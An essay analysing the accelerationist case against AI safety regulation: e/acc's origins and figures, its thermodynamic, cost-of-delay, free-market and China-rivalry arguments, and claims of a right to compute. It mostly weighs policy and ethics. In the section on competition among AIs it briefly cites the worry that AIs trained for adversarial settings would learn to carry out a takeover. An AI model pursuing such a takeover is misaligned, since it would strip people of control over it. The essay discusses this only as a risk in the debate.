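# The accelerationist case against AI safety advocacy: computing as a right and safety as a pretext

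## The two camps and the vocabulary of the dispute

The accelerationist case against AI safety advocacy is that governments have no good reason to restrict the development of artificial intelligence. Most of the arguments are American, and most have been made since 2022. They come from technologists, investors, policy institutes and public officials, who form a loose alliance at best. Much of the case rests on the claims that people have a right to own and use computing power and that warnings about AI danger serve interests other than safety, such as those of large companies that want fewer competitors. In this dispute, an accelerationist is someone who believes AI should advance as fast as possible and opposes restrictions meant to slow it or require permission for it.

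AI safety advocacy is public and political work to reduce severe risks from AI through research, standards, law or slower development. The risks range from criminals using AI to build weapons to the loss of human control over very capable systems, which some advocates think could end in extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Californian non-profit, turned to these risks in 2005. *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, says that for years people in the technology industry supported such research more out of goodwill than serious engagement. That changed after OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in late 2022.

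### What safety advocates ask for

Most demands concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The mildest is testing, in which the developer or an outside evaluator checks before release whether a model can, say, help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Disclosure rules require the developer to publish its safety plans and report test results or accidents. Licensing goes much further than disclosure, because the company needs the government's permission to proceed and can't simply file its papers and go ahead. A pause stops the work for a fixed time or until some condition is met.

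Many of these proposals need a way to decide which developers they cover, and the usual answer relies on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, which a training program adjusts step by step until the model predicts text well. Engineers estimate the work involved with a rule of thumb:

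training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The six stands for about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four more to work out the correction. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore takes roughly 10^26 operations. Lawmakers have often chosen that figure as the compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. A compute threshold is practical because a developer can calculate the number before training begins and few organisations can afford to reach it. Its weakness is that it measures computation rather than ability, and as methods improve developers can obtain the same dangerous ability with less computation.

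Some companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can watch for misuse and withdraw a model that turns out badly. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall it, and a user with modest skill can retrain it to drop its safeguards. Rules that assume a company keeps control of its product fit such models poorly, which is why people who publish or build on open weights have often fought proposals aimed at much larger firms.

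Safety advocates do not all want the same measures. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop developing anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. If they refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter also asked for more ordinary measures, namely auditing, certification and monitoring. More than a thousand people initially signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI" that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed. Their signatures did much to strengthen the suspicion that safety talk was good for business. Dodds reports in *Inside the political split between AI designers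 that could decide our future* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a far more extreme position. He wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI development and would have states enforce it by military action. A successful objection to that ban may not apply to a milder measure, such as a duty to publish test results.

### How effective accelerationism began

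Effective accelerationism, written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", gave the opposition its name and much of its vocabulary. The earliest known trace is a May 2022 newsletter by four authors writing under their Twitter handles: @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. Beff Jezos announced the idea on Twitter the same month and has since admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation. On July 10, 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which derives a duty to speed up technology from the physics of energy and entropy. At the end they credit "the original post by Swarthy", a name that matches none of the four handles. It is unclear whether Swarthy is one of the four under another name or someone else.

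The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good. Many effective altruists prioritize the risk of an AI catastrophe, and accelerationists call people who do so "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. The founders are less dismissive of technical safety work than the slogans suggest. Bayeslord said that e/acc does not object to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and called it valuable "reliability engineering", but still wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

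In 2023 the label spread among wealthy people. The New Atlantis names as supporters Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z); Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator; and founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom. Some of them added "e/acc" to their online profiles. Andreessen published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World" in June and the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October. The manifesto is about 5,000 words long and, as Fortune (2023) noted, ends with a list of enemies.

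The movement's members are almost impossible to count because there is no organisation to join. Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates who had hoped to find allies in e/acc, told Dodds that he could find no conferences, meetings or foundations. Supporters did hold parties, including a gathering of about 65 people organised by the AI engineer Rohan Pandey and an e/acc club night in San Francisco that drew hundreds in November 2023. People who put the e/acc tag on their profiles also differ in what they believe. Pandey believes that builders of AI carry out the "thermodynamic will of the universe", while the venture capitalist Nick Davidov told Dodds that he simply expects growth to pay for repairing whatever harm progress does. Their politics differ too. An informal Twitter poll of supporters split about evenly between left and right, and in a post that Xenogothic's *Effective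 Accelerationism* (2023) reproduces, Tan described himself as a moderate Democrat and e/acc as nonpartisan.

Supporters were quick to sort events into two camps. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, Andreessen posted "E/acc!" the next day, which Fortune (2023) took as confirmation that he saw the affair as accelerationists against doomers. Verdon, who ran the Beff Jezos account, said that no one would trust doomers again. But a person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that extinction risk played little part and that the directors feared Altman was gathering power and escaping their oversight. This account comes from one anonymous source, but later reports that staff had complained of Altman's dishonesty fit it better than they fit a dismissal over beliefs about AI risk.

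Few people knew that Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and former quantum computing engineer at Google, ran the account until Forbes named him in December 2023. A voice analysis by the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver supported the identification, and Forbes defended the disclosure as in the public interest. Verdon did not contest it. He posted a photograph under his own name the next day, and by the end of the month he was giving podcast interviews as himself, according to Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*. Mollman also describes Verdon as the founder of Extropic, a start-up then developing AI hardware out of public view. The movement's best-known voice therefore had a commercial stake in the growth of computing, much as accelerationists say their opponents have a stake in regulation. That stake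 is a reason to examine his arguments carefully, but it does not refute them.

E/acc differs from the older accelerationism of the British philosopher Nick Land. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land describes capitalism as a runaway process with no purpose beyond its own growth and mankind as "its temporary host, not its master". Most e/acc supporters expect acceleration to make people richer and healthier. E/acc still draws on Land, however. The *Notes* credit him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and Sobchak reports in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* that Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint".

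### Four groups that oppose safety rules

E/acc is one of four groups that outsiders often conflate. Its committed members value the growth of intelligence and energy use for its own sake, and some would accept machines as humanity's successors. The *Notes* profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The movement has offered little on legislation beyond opposition.

Venture investors have a more concrete goal. They want the start-ups they fund to be able to build and sell AI products without asking permission or paying for compliance departments. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described Andreessen's manifesto as a bolder attack on technology regulation than Silicon Valley had heard for years. It also noted that Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, listened to him. Investors can dislike a licensing regime without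 holding any theory about entropy, but Andreessen belongs to both groups, which partly explains the confusion.

Free-market policy institutes, such as the Cato Institute, the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, were arguing against advance regulation of new technology well before e/acc existed. They support permissionless innovation, the principle that new technology should be lawful by default and regulated only after someone has shown harm. They would say much the same of drones or medical devices. They write testimony, legal analysis and legislative proposals, and many of their scholars accept that courts should punish fraud committed using AI or award compensation for injuries it causes. Their position does not rely on the thermodynamics of the *Notes*, so refuting the thermodynamics does not refute it.

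The officials can set the policies that the other groups can only lobby for. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, served as President Trump's "AI czar", the White House's lead adviser on AI, until March 2026. Curi (2026) reports in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* that he has continued to advise the president and to argue for light regulation. At a public event in September 2026, Sacks said that developers should be responsible for making their products safe, according to ChinaTechNews.com staff in *Trump says he will appoint a new AI adviser, without providing details* (2026). Trump has used stronger language, calling the fear that a superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown*. He holds that existing criminal and civil law can deal with whatever harm AI does.

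Officials also want things that a libertarian might not, including an enormous building programme for data centres and government power over the companies that run them. An administration that rejects safety legislation can still intervene in the affairs of a particular laboratory. Curi mentions a "high-profile fight" between Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an administration role in the release of Anthropic's Mythos model.

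People move between the groups. Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office, was Andreessen Horowitz's first employee, and Sriram Krishnan worked at the firm before he became a White House adviser on AI. Curi listed both as possible successors to Sacks. But the officials who oversee AI do not all come from investment firms. Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, spent eight months coordinating the departments that handle AI, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. In October 2026, the post of AI czar went to Jay Clayton, the national intelligence chief. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reports that he will lead a body called the "Super Intelligence Force".

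Some civil-liberties groups and open-source developers share the accelerationists' conclusions but not their premises, so it would be a mistake to call them accelerationists. In the 1990s the United States treated encryption software as a munition and controlled its export, and programmers campaigned for the right to share it across borders. Many open-source programmers at the time also held that no one should restrict the use of public code or hold its authors liable for what users did. People in this tradition may well oppose requiring a licence to publish model weights. They tend to distrust concentrated power, including that of large technology companies, and many want strict limits on police surveillance and commercial data collection.

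The safety side is also close to a separate group, scholars of AI ethics. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, dismissed the founders of e/acc as fanatics, but AI ethics scholars often have little patience with talk of extinction either. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies both movements, told Dodds that effective altruists and accelerationists are having "a family dispute" that leaves out discrimination, algorithmic bias and the environmental cost of AI.

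### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

- May 2022: Four pseudonymous authors launch e/acc.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter.
- May 2023: AI company leaders sign the statement on extinction risk.
- October 2023: Andreessen publishes the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto".
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days.
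- December 2023: Forbes identifies Beff Jezos as Verdon.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes the AI safety bill SB 1047.
- December 2024: Trump, newly elected, chooses Sacks as his AI czar.
- April 2025: Montana enacts a right-to-compute law.
- July 2025: The US Senate rejects a moratorium on state AI laws.
- August 2025: Technology investors and executives launch Leading the Future, a pro-AI campaign fund.
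- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- March 2026: Sacks leaves his White House post.
- September 2026: Trump announces an "AI Force".
- October 2026: Trump names Clayton AI czar.
- November 2026: Americans vote in the midterm elections.

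## Why accelerationists hold that slowing AI is wrong

An opponent of a restriction on AI can argue that it is unwise because it would do more harm than good. New evidence about that harm or about the danger the restriction addresses can change this judgment. An opponent can also argue that the restriction is illegitimate because the government has no right to impose it, even if it would do some good. Many people, for instance, would object to the police seizing a printing press to stop a false rumour, and would not first ask how much harm the rumour had done.

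Accelerationists often argue from consequences in language that suggests the government has no right to act. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) called the Precautionary Principle "deeply immoral". The principle holds, roughly, that a technology should wait until its makers can show that it is safe. He also described deaths that AI would have prevented if it had not been delayed as "a form of murder". Yet a few months earlier, in "Why AI Will Save the World", he had accepted some restrictions, writing that if someone identifies a new harmful use of AI, "we ban that use". He objects to restricting the technology itself, mostly because of what would happen if governments did. The claim that restrictions are illegitimate whatever their consequences depends more on rights, such as a right to own computers. The arguments from physics, from the harm done by delay, from the limits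 of central control and from rivalry with China all depend on facts, so evidence can weaken them.

### The thermodynamic argument

Beff Jezos and bayeslord gave e/acc its most ambitious argument in the *Notes*. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to arrange itself so that it captures and disperses more of that energy.
2. Life, intelligence and markets are all products of this tendency.
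3. People should help the tendency along.
4. Restrictions on AI hold it back, and so they are wrong.

The second premise is that companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. On this view, capitalism is a form of intelligence because it moves resources to the organisations that serve civilisation best.

The first premise comes from the physicist Jeremy England, who called the process dissipative adaptation. He started from an earlier result about processes that rarely run backwards. A billiard ball that rolls to a stop warms the cloth a little. The cloth could in principle cool down and kick the ball back into motion, but the more heat a process gives off, the less likely its reversal becomes. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, used this relationship to compare two states, A and B, that a system might reach from the same starting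 point in the same time:

ln(P_A / P_B) = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

P is the probability of reaching a state, and each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements make up the state. R is the probability that the process runs in reverse, which is higher when there are few barriers along the way. Ψ is the average heat released divided by the temperature, and Φ is a correction that grows with fluctuations in that heat.

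State A is therefore more likely when the system releases more heat on the way to it, if the other terms are equal, which they often aren't. Perunov and colleagues call the equation a "tug-of-war among competing effects" and point out that a system can also release a lot of heat by cycling through the same states. Beff Jezos and bayeslord kept only the heat term when they wrote that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy.

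Physicists still dispute how far even the careful version applies. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" and cites a simulation of simple chemistry, by England and two colleagues, in which the final states absorbed less work than the states before them. England had also derived a minimum for the energy a self-replicating system dissipates, which many readers took as a universal link between dissipation and how fast replicators grow and decay. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no such link can exist, because growth and decay are separate physical processes. *A Drive towards Thermodynamic Efficiency for Dissipative Structures in Chemical Reaction Networks* supports a weaker claim, describing living things as structures that thermodynamics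 favours because they let stored energy disperse where it otherwise could not. England himself wrote in 2015, in a passage that a commenter quotes under *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, that it should seem "too simple an idea to be true".

That essay, published on the forum LessWrong, tests the theory on larger systems. England's equation applies to a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings while an outside force does work on it. This describes the Earth, which is driven by sunlight, but not the universe as a whole, since nothing outside is known to drive it. Mercury absorbs and emits roughly as much solar energy as the Earth but has no life. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* also shows that throwing a mass of nutrients into a black hole produces far more entropy than feeding them to bacteria, so anyone who took producing entropy as a guide to conduct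 would have to prefer the black hole.

Better physics would not justify the third premise, because a description of what tends to happen does not settle what people ought to do. A reader commenting on the *Notes* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to feed younger organisms. Accelerationists can answer that they value life and intelligence for their own sake and consult physics only on how to get more of both. That view is coherent, but the argument then depends on a value that someone who cares more about the people now alive than about the total amount of intelligence can reject. The kind of intelligence that results also matters. Beff Jezos and bayeslord dismiss the worry that unconscious machines might replace people, arguing that such "zombies" would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They give no evidence for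 this, and Eck reports in a profile of England that England avoids the word "consciousness" as too loaded.

Someone can share the accelerationists' goal without wanting to reach it as fast as possible. Suppose that civilisation ought to spread through the galaxy and that the expansion could last a billion years. Delaying it by one year would lose about a billionth of it, while extinction would lose all of it. An accelerationist should therefore accept the delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in a billion. E/acc's best reply is that no authority can tell which delays make people safer. That may be true, but it is a claim about governments and does not follow from thermodynamics.

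### The cost of delay

Andreessen's main argument needs no physics and has persuaded many people who have never heard of England:

1. AI will prevent a large number of deaths.
2. If governments slow AI down, some people will die whom it would have saved.
3. The danger that a delay would avert is too small to justify those deaths.
4. Governments should therefore not slow AI down.

He lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix, and calls the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation". The first two premises are plausible, although nobody knows the numbers. Drug regulators face the same problem, because patients die while useful medicines are in trials. Few people call the trials murder, since some medicines turn out to be deadly, but plenty of economists think the trials take too long.

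An illustrative calculation shows what the third premise requires. Suppose that AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, about a tenth of all deaths. A one-year delay then costs 6 million lives. Suppose also that the catastrophe in question would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, and leave future generations out of the count. The delay breaks even when

reduction in the chance of catastrophe = 6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0007

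or about 0.07 percentage points. If a year of extra safety work lowers the chance by more than that, the delay saves lives on average. The next table varies the number of deaths prevented and shows how much of the danger the year would have to remove, for people who start from different estimates of it.

| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Break-even reduction (percentage points) | Share of a 10% danger | Share of a 1% danger | Share of a 0.1% danger |
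|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.012 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 6 million | 0.073 | 0.7% | 7.3% | 73% |
| 60 million | 0.73 | 7.3% | 73% | impossible |

If a one-year delay would lead to 6 million deaths, someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% should accept it if it removes even a hundredth of that danger. Someone who puts the probability at 0.1% should accept it only if the year's work removes almost three quarters of the danger, which is a lot to expect. Below about 0.07%, the delay isn't justified even if it removes all the danger. Two people can therefore agree on the value of medicine and on how to count lives but disagree completely about delay because they disagree about the probability of catastrophe.

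Other assumptions change the break-even figure less. If the people whom AI saves would gain 20 years each, and the average person alive has 40 years left, counting years instead of lives halves it. The length of the delay matters more. On the same assumptions, a rule that delays a release by one week would lose about 115,000 lives, and would break even if it reduced the risk by only about 0.0014 percentage points, or one chance in 71,000. A duty to publish test results may not delay a release at all.

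Andreessen treats the probability of extinction as close to zero. In his essay he calls the idea that AI would decide to kill people "a profound category error", because AI is not alive and has no goals. But a system does not have to be alive to pursue an objective. A chess program, for example, plays to win. Companies now sell AI agents that work towards an assigned objective over many steps, so Andreessen's comparison of AI with a toaster is less convincing than it was in 2023. He also asks what observation could falsify the prediction of catastrophe. That is a fair question, and nobody has an experiment that yields a probability of extinction. But confidence that the probability is below 0.07% needs evidence too.

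The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, has since made the most careful case for speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine, so if only existing people count, even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to the 2014 book, had already noted that this way of counting "favors speed". People who are not accelerationists can reach a similar result. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and its model implies that selfish people who want to survive should gamble even more.

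Bostrom's comparison makes a large risk acceptable when the alternative is never to build superintelligence, but it is easy to misuse because the alternative to building it this year may be to build it next year. Suppose that superintelligence would end death altogether, so that a year's delay would mean about 60 million more deaths, or 0.73% of the world's population. The delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.73 percentage points, say from 20% to 19%. The case for waiting therefore depends on how fast the risk falls during the delay. Bostrom finds that for many settings of his models the best course is to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. That makes most sense if safety researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, which would favour a late pause over an early one.

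In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush and called accelerationism "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. But Bostrom offers counting only existing people as one element of a more complicated ethics, not as the correct view all things considered, and he warns in the introduction that he left out the perspective on which preventing extinction matters most. Andreessen has less excuse for leaving out future people. In his manifesto he hopes for a population of 50 billion or more, and anyone who counts those people as a benefit of growth should also count their absence as a loss from extinction.

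### Permissionless innovation and competition among AIs

Suppose that the danger is real. Accelerationists can still argue that governments would handle it worse than a free market would. This is the case for permissionless innovation:

1. Nobody can predict the effects of a new technology well enough to write good rules in advance.
2. Many competing developers find its uses and its faults faster than a central authority can.
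3. Courts, police and defensive technology can deal with the harms that appear.
4. The government should therefore allow AI by default and act against particular harms.

Andreessen supports the first premise with the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and that no planner can collect it. The *Notes* add that regulators work with crude models of a chaotic system, that information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and that the whole hierarchy fails if the people at the top are corrupt. Competition among many AIs has no such single point of failure. If one developer's system turns out to be dangerous, others can be used against it. Andreessen similarly says that the abilities that help criminals also help the people whose job is to stop them, for instance in cyberdefence and biological defence.

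Beff Jezos and bayeslord support the second premise with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. They infer that regulation slows progress because it reduces variety. The theorem concerns reproductive success, though, and the product or company that spreads most successfully may not be the best one for people. Variation also helps a population only if its members can fail separately. When a start-up with a bad product goes bankrupt, its competitors learn from the mistake. Nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that killed everyone, and a smaller disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, could still do harm that outweighs the benefit of any later correction.

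The third premise is weakest for the same kind of harm. Andreessen notes that hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, and Trump now argues much the same when he says that existing law can deal with AI. *Why AI may not save the World*, an investor's reply to Andreessen, points out that laws against killing have not stopped killings. Punishment comes after the harm, and a company that caused a million deaths could not pay compensation for them. Andreessen anticipates part of this objection and proposes using defensive AI to prevent harm. That should work well where defence is quick. Engineers can sometimes repair a software flaw within a day, but a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, however fast a computer designs it.

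A world of many AIs may also be less varied than it looks, since thousands of products can run on a handful of models and share their flaws. Rivalry also changes what developers build. A speaker on *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, worried that AIs trained to succeed in adversarial settings, above all in war, would be learning to carry out the takeover that people fear. Accelerationists reasonably answer that a single authority with control over all advanced AI would be dangerous too. It could fall into bad hands, or established companies could bend it to their advantage, using sincere campaigners as cover, as Andreessen says the big banks did with the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010.

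This is a good argument against a central licensing body but a poor one against testing. If nobody can predict what a new model will do, there is more reason to examine it before millions of people use it. Andreessen complained in 2023 that safety advocates could not say how anyone would know that AI was entering "a danger zone". Tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen or break into a power grid are an attempt to find out, and they don't require a planner to decide what anyone may build.

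Andreessen's firm, a16z, has not changed its position much. In January 2026 it reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast in which Andreessen argues that open markets rather than regulation should shape AI's future. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reports that Andreessen told an interviewer that year he had written the original essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

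### Rivalry with China

The last argument appeals to people who have no objection to regulation as such:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain great economic and military power.
2. The Chinese government would use that power to control people at home and abroad.
3. Safety rules slow the United States down and leave China free to catch up.
4. The United States should therefore not adopt them.

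Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* (Guzman, 2023) summarised the plan at the end of his essay as letting companies build freely and having the West compete against China. *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI in summer 2025, argued that China was still behind but had momentum from its lively open-weight industry and aggressive chip design programme, and that a high growth rate can overturn a lead within a few years. It also noted that AI is not a single technology and that different countries lead in different parts of it, which makes it harder to say what winning the race would mean.

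How much safety rules slow AI development depends on the rule. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late-2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post whose author sides with safety advocates, estimates the cost of bills then under discussion in California and New York. The bills called for the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities. The post puts the cost of testing at about $25 million, against $25 billion or more to train a future leading model. People who worked at AI laboratories thought staff time and delays would raise the total to about 1% of training costs, and the author allows another 1% for the next round of demands. If the United States had ten times China's computing power, as the post estimates, these costs would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 times.

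Chip exports matter much more. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. Allowing sales of advanced chips to China could cut the ratio to about two. Someone who believed the China argument would therefore put export controls first, yet Sacks, then AI czar, worked to loosen them while opposing safety regulation. His record does not show that the argument is wrong. Some safety rules might even help the United States. California's law requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and Chinese spies are among the likely thieves.

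The estimate covers only mild rules, and the argument is much stronger against severe ones. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. A three-month wait for a licence would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and a six-month pause by the United States alone would use up a quarter to a half. If the real lead is only months, as the best Chinese open-weight models suggest, such a pause could erase it. Most advocates of a pause accept this and ask for a treaty that also binds China. Accelerationists doubt that China would comply, and the treaty would need an inspection system that no one has yet put in place.

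The argument for staying ahead in AI can also support caution. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* expects superintelligence to give a "decisive military advantage" and urges the democracies to stay ahead of China, but it also warns that the risks are greatest in a tight race. On that view, a country wants a lead partly so that it can slow down at a dangerous moment, and it loses that benefit if it treats every safety measure as a defeat.

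The China argument is also in tension with the argument that delaying AI causes deaths. If the United States slows down and China does not, Chinese laboratories will make some of the medical discoveries, and the American delay will cause fewer deaths than the calculation assumes. One speaker on Cognitive Revolution said that he did not care which country cured cancer. Andreessen could reply that a cure from an authoritarian superpower would do political harm. But he would then be weighing lives against political freedom, and could no longer call a delay wrong only because it causes deaths.

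## The argument that computing is a right

The argument from rights starts from a claimed right to compute, meaning a right to own and use computing tools for lawful purposes without government restriction. Supporters argue for it roughly as follows:

1. People have rights to property and to free expression.
2. Computers are property, and they are also tools for thinking and speaking.
3. The rights to property and expression therefore cover owning and using computers.
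4. A government may limit such an activity only if the limit passes strict scrutiny.
5. Compute thresholds and licences for AI models do not pass.

The *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill that the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) offers to state legislators, describes restrictions on computing as infringing "citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". It would permit only restrictions that pass strict scrutiny, an American constitutional test that requires them to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Barkley and Chinault, who work for the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, put the principle more simply: "Lawful computing should be presumed free".

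American courts use three main levels of review, and the choice among them often decides the case. Economic legislation usually gets the rational-basis test, which any conceivable justification can satisfy. *The Right to Compute*, an essay in praise of Montana's law, compares the use of this test to an office dispute in which a boss orders the sales staff to write all their letters by hand, an employee complains with evidence, and the vice-president upholds the order for reasons the boss never gave.

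| Test | What the restriction needs | Where courts commonly apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | A conceivable link to a legitimate aim | Ordinary economic rules |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial link to an important aim | Rules on the time, place or manner of speech |
| Strict scrutiny | Narrow tailoring to a compelling aim | Rules that single out speech for its content |

### How far property and expression reach

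A laptop is property, but ownership gives fairly weak protection against regulation in the United States. Since the late 1930s, federal courts have judged most economic rules by the deferential rational-basis test. Landowners, for example, need permission to build a factory, and few people think this requirement abolishes property rights.

Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law, AB 2013, on property grounds, arguing that the law took the company's trade secrets without compensation. AB 2013 makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that the court thought the property claim, as xAI had pleaded it, was unlikely to succeed. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI had not described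 its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field.

The company did a little better on speech. It asked for strict scrutiny, but Bernal treated the disclosures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that he also saw "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" for xAI later on. xAI appealed, but not all free-speech advocates want the First Amendment to block AI regulation. In July the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about AI (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

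Expression is the stronger foundation for a right to compute. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), also by Barkley, calls the computer "a technological amplification of human cognition", like the abacus and the slide rule. Courts sometimes protect the tools of speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers. Scientific American's opinion article *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?* suggests a similar argument about AI, that a cap on computation would limit how much prose, music and video people could produce with it.

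But newspapers still pay ordinary taxes and obey the fire code, and the government can regulate amplifiers too. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a New York rule requiring performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound system and technician. The Constitution protects music, but the rule controlled volume rather than content, so it needed to pass only intermediate scrutiny. A compute threshold is more like a volume limit than a ban on a song, because it applies at the same number of operations whether the model writes essays or forecasts the weather.

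Much recent scholarship concerns what AI systems produce. In *AI + 1A*, written for the advocacy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that readers have a right to receive information whatever its source. He relies on cases such as *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans ask the post office in writing to deliver foreign communist propaganda. He also argues that an AI company makes editorial choices, as a newspaper does, when it selects training data and sets guardrails. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, agrees that many chatbot answers are protected speech. The first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to decide whether they are, and the case settled.

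The constitutional scholar Alexander Tsesis objects that rights presuppose consciousness and moral agency, so AI systems shouldn't hold them. Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* summarises his fear that strict scrutiny would make labelling and safety rules much harder to pass. His point about consciousness doesn't answer Barthold, who claims the rights for readers and companies, not for the chatbot. But Barthold's argument doesn't establish a general right to compute, because a right to read an answer doesn't include a right to unlimited processing power for producing it. He also accepts that a state may regulate an AI company's cybersecurity, data practices and energy use.

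### A liberty or an entitlement

A right to computing could be a liberty, which mostly requires other people not to stop owners from using their computers. It could also be an entitlement, which would require a taxpayer or a company to supply people with a computer or with time on a data centre's processors.

Accelerationists treat computing as a freedom from government restriction rather than an entitlement to computing resources. The James Madison Institute article describes a right-to-compute law as "a firewall against this kind of creeping technocratic control". The model bill restrains only governments, so it doesn't help a student who can't afford a graphics card or a customer whose cloud provider closes their account. Barthold is openly hostile to entitlements in this field, and dismisses as "media socialism" the theory that people have a right to see their opinions reflected in a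 newspaper or in an AI model's training data.

The same writers cause some confusion by talking about access. Barkley and Chinault say that the laws protect "lawful access to computational tools". But in everyday use, "access to health care" usually means that someone provides the care, and academics who ask for access to compute often want the government to pay for it, as the US National Science Foundation has done in a pilot programme since 2024. The James Madison Institute article adds that access to computing increasingly determines who can participate fully in economic and civic life. That supports an entitlement at least as well as a liberty, because poverty can exclude people just as a ban can. An argument for the liberty alone would be better based on ownership and speech than on opportunity.

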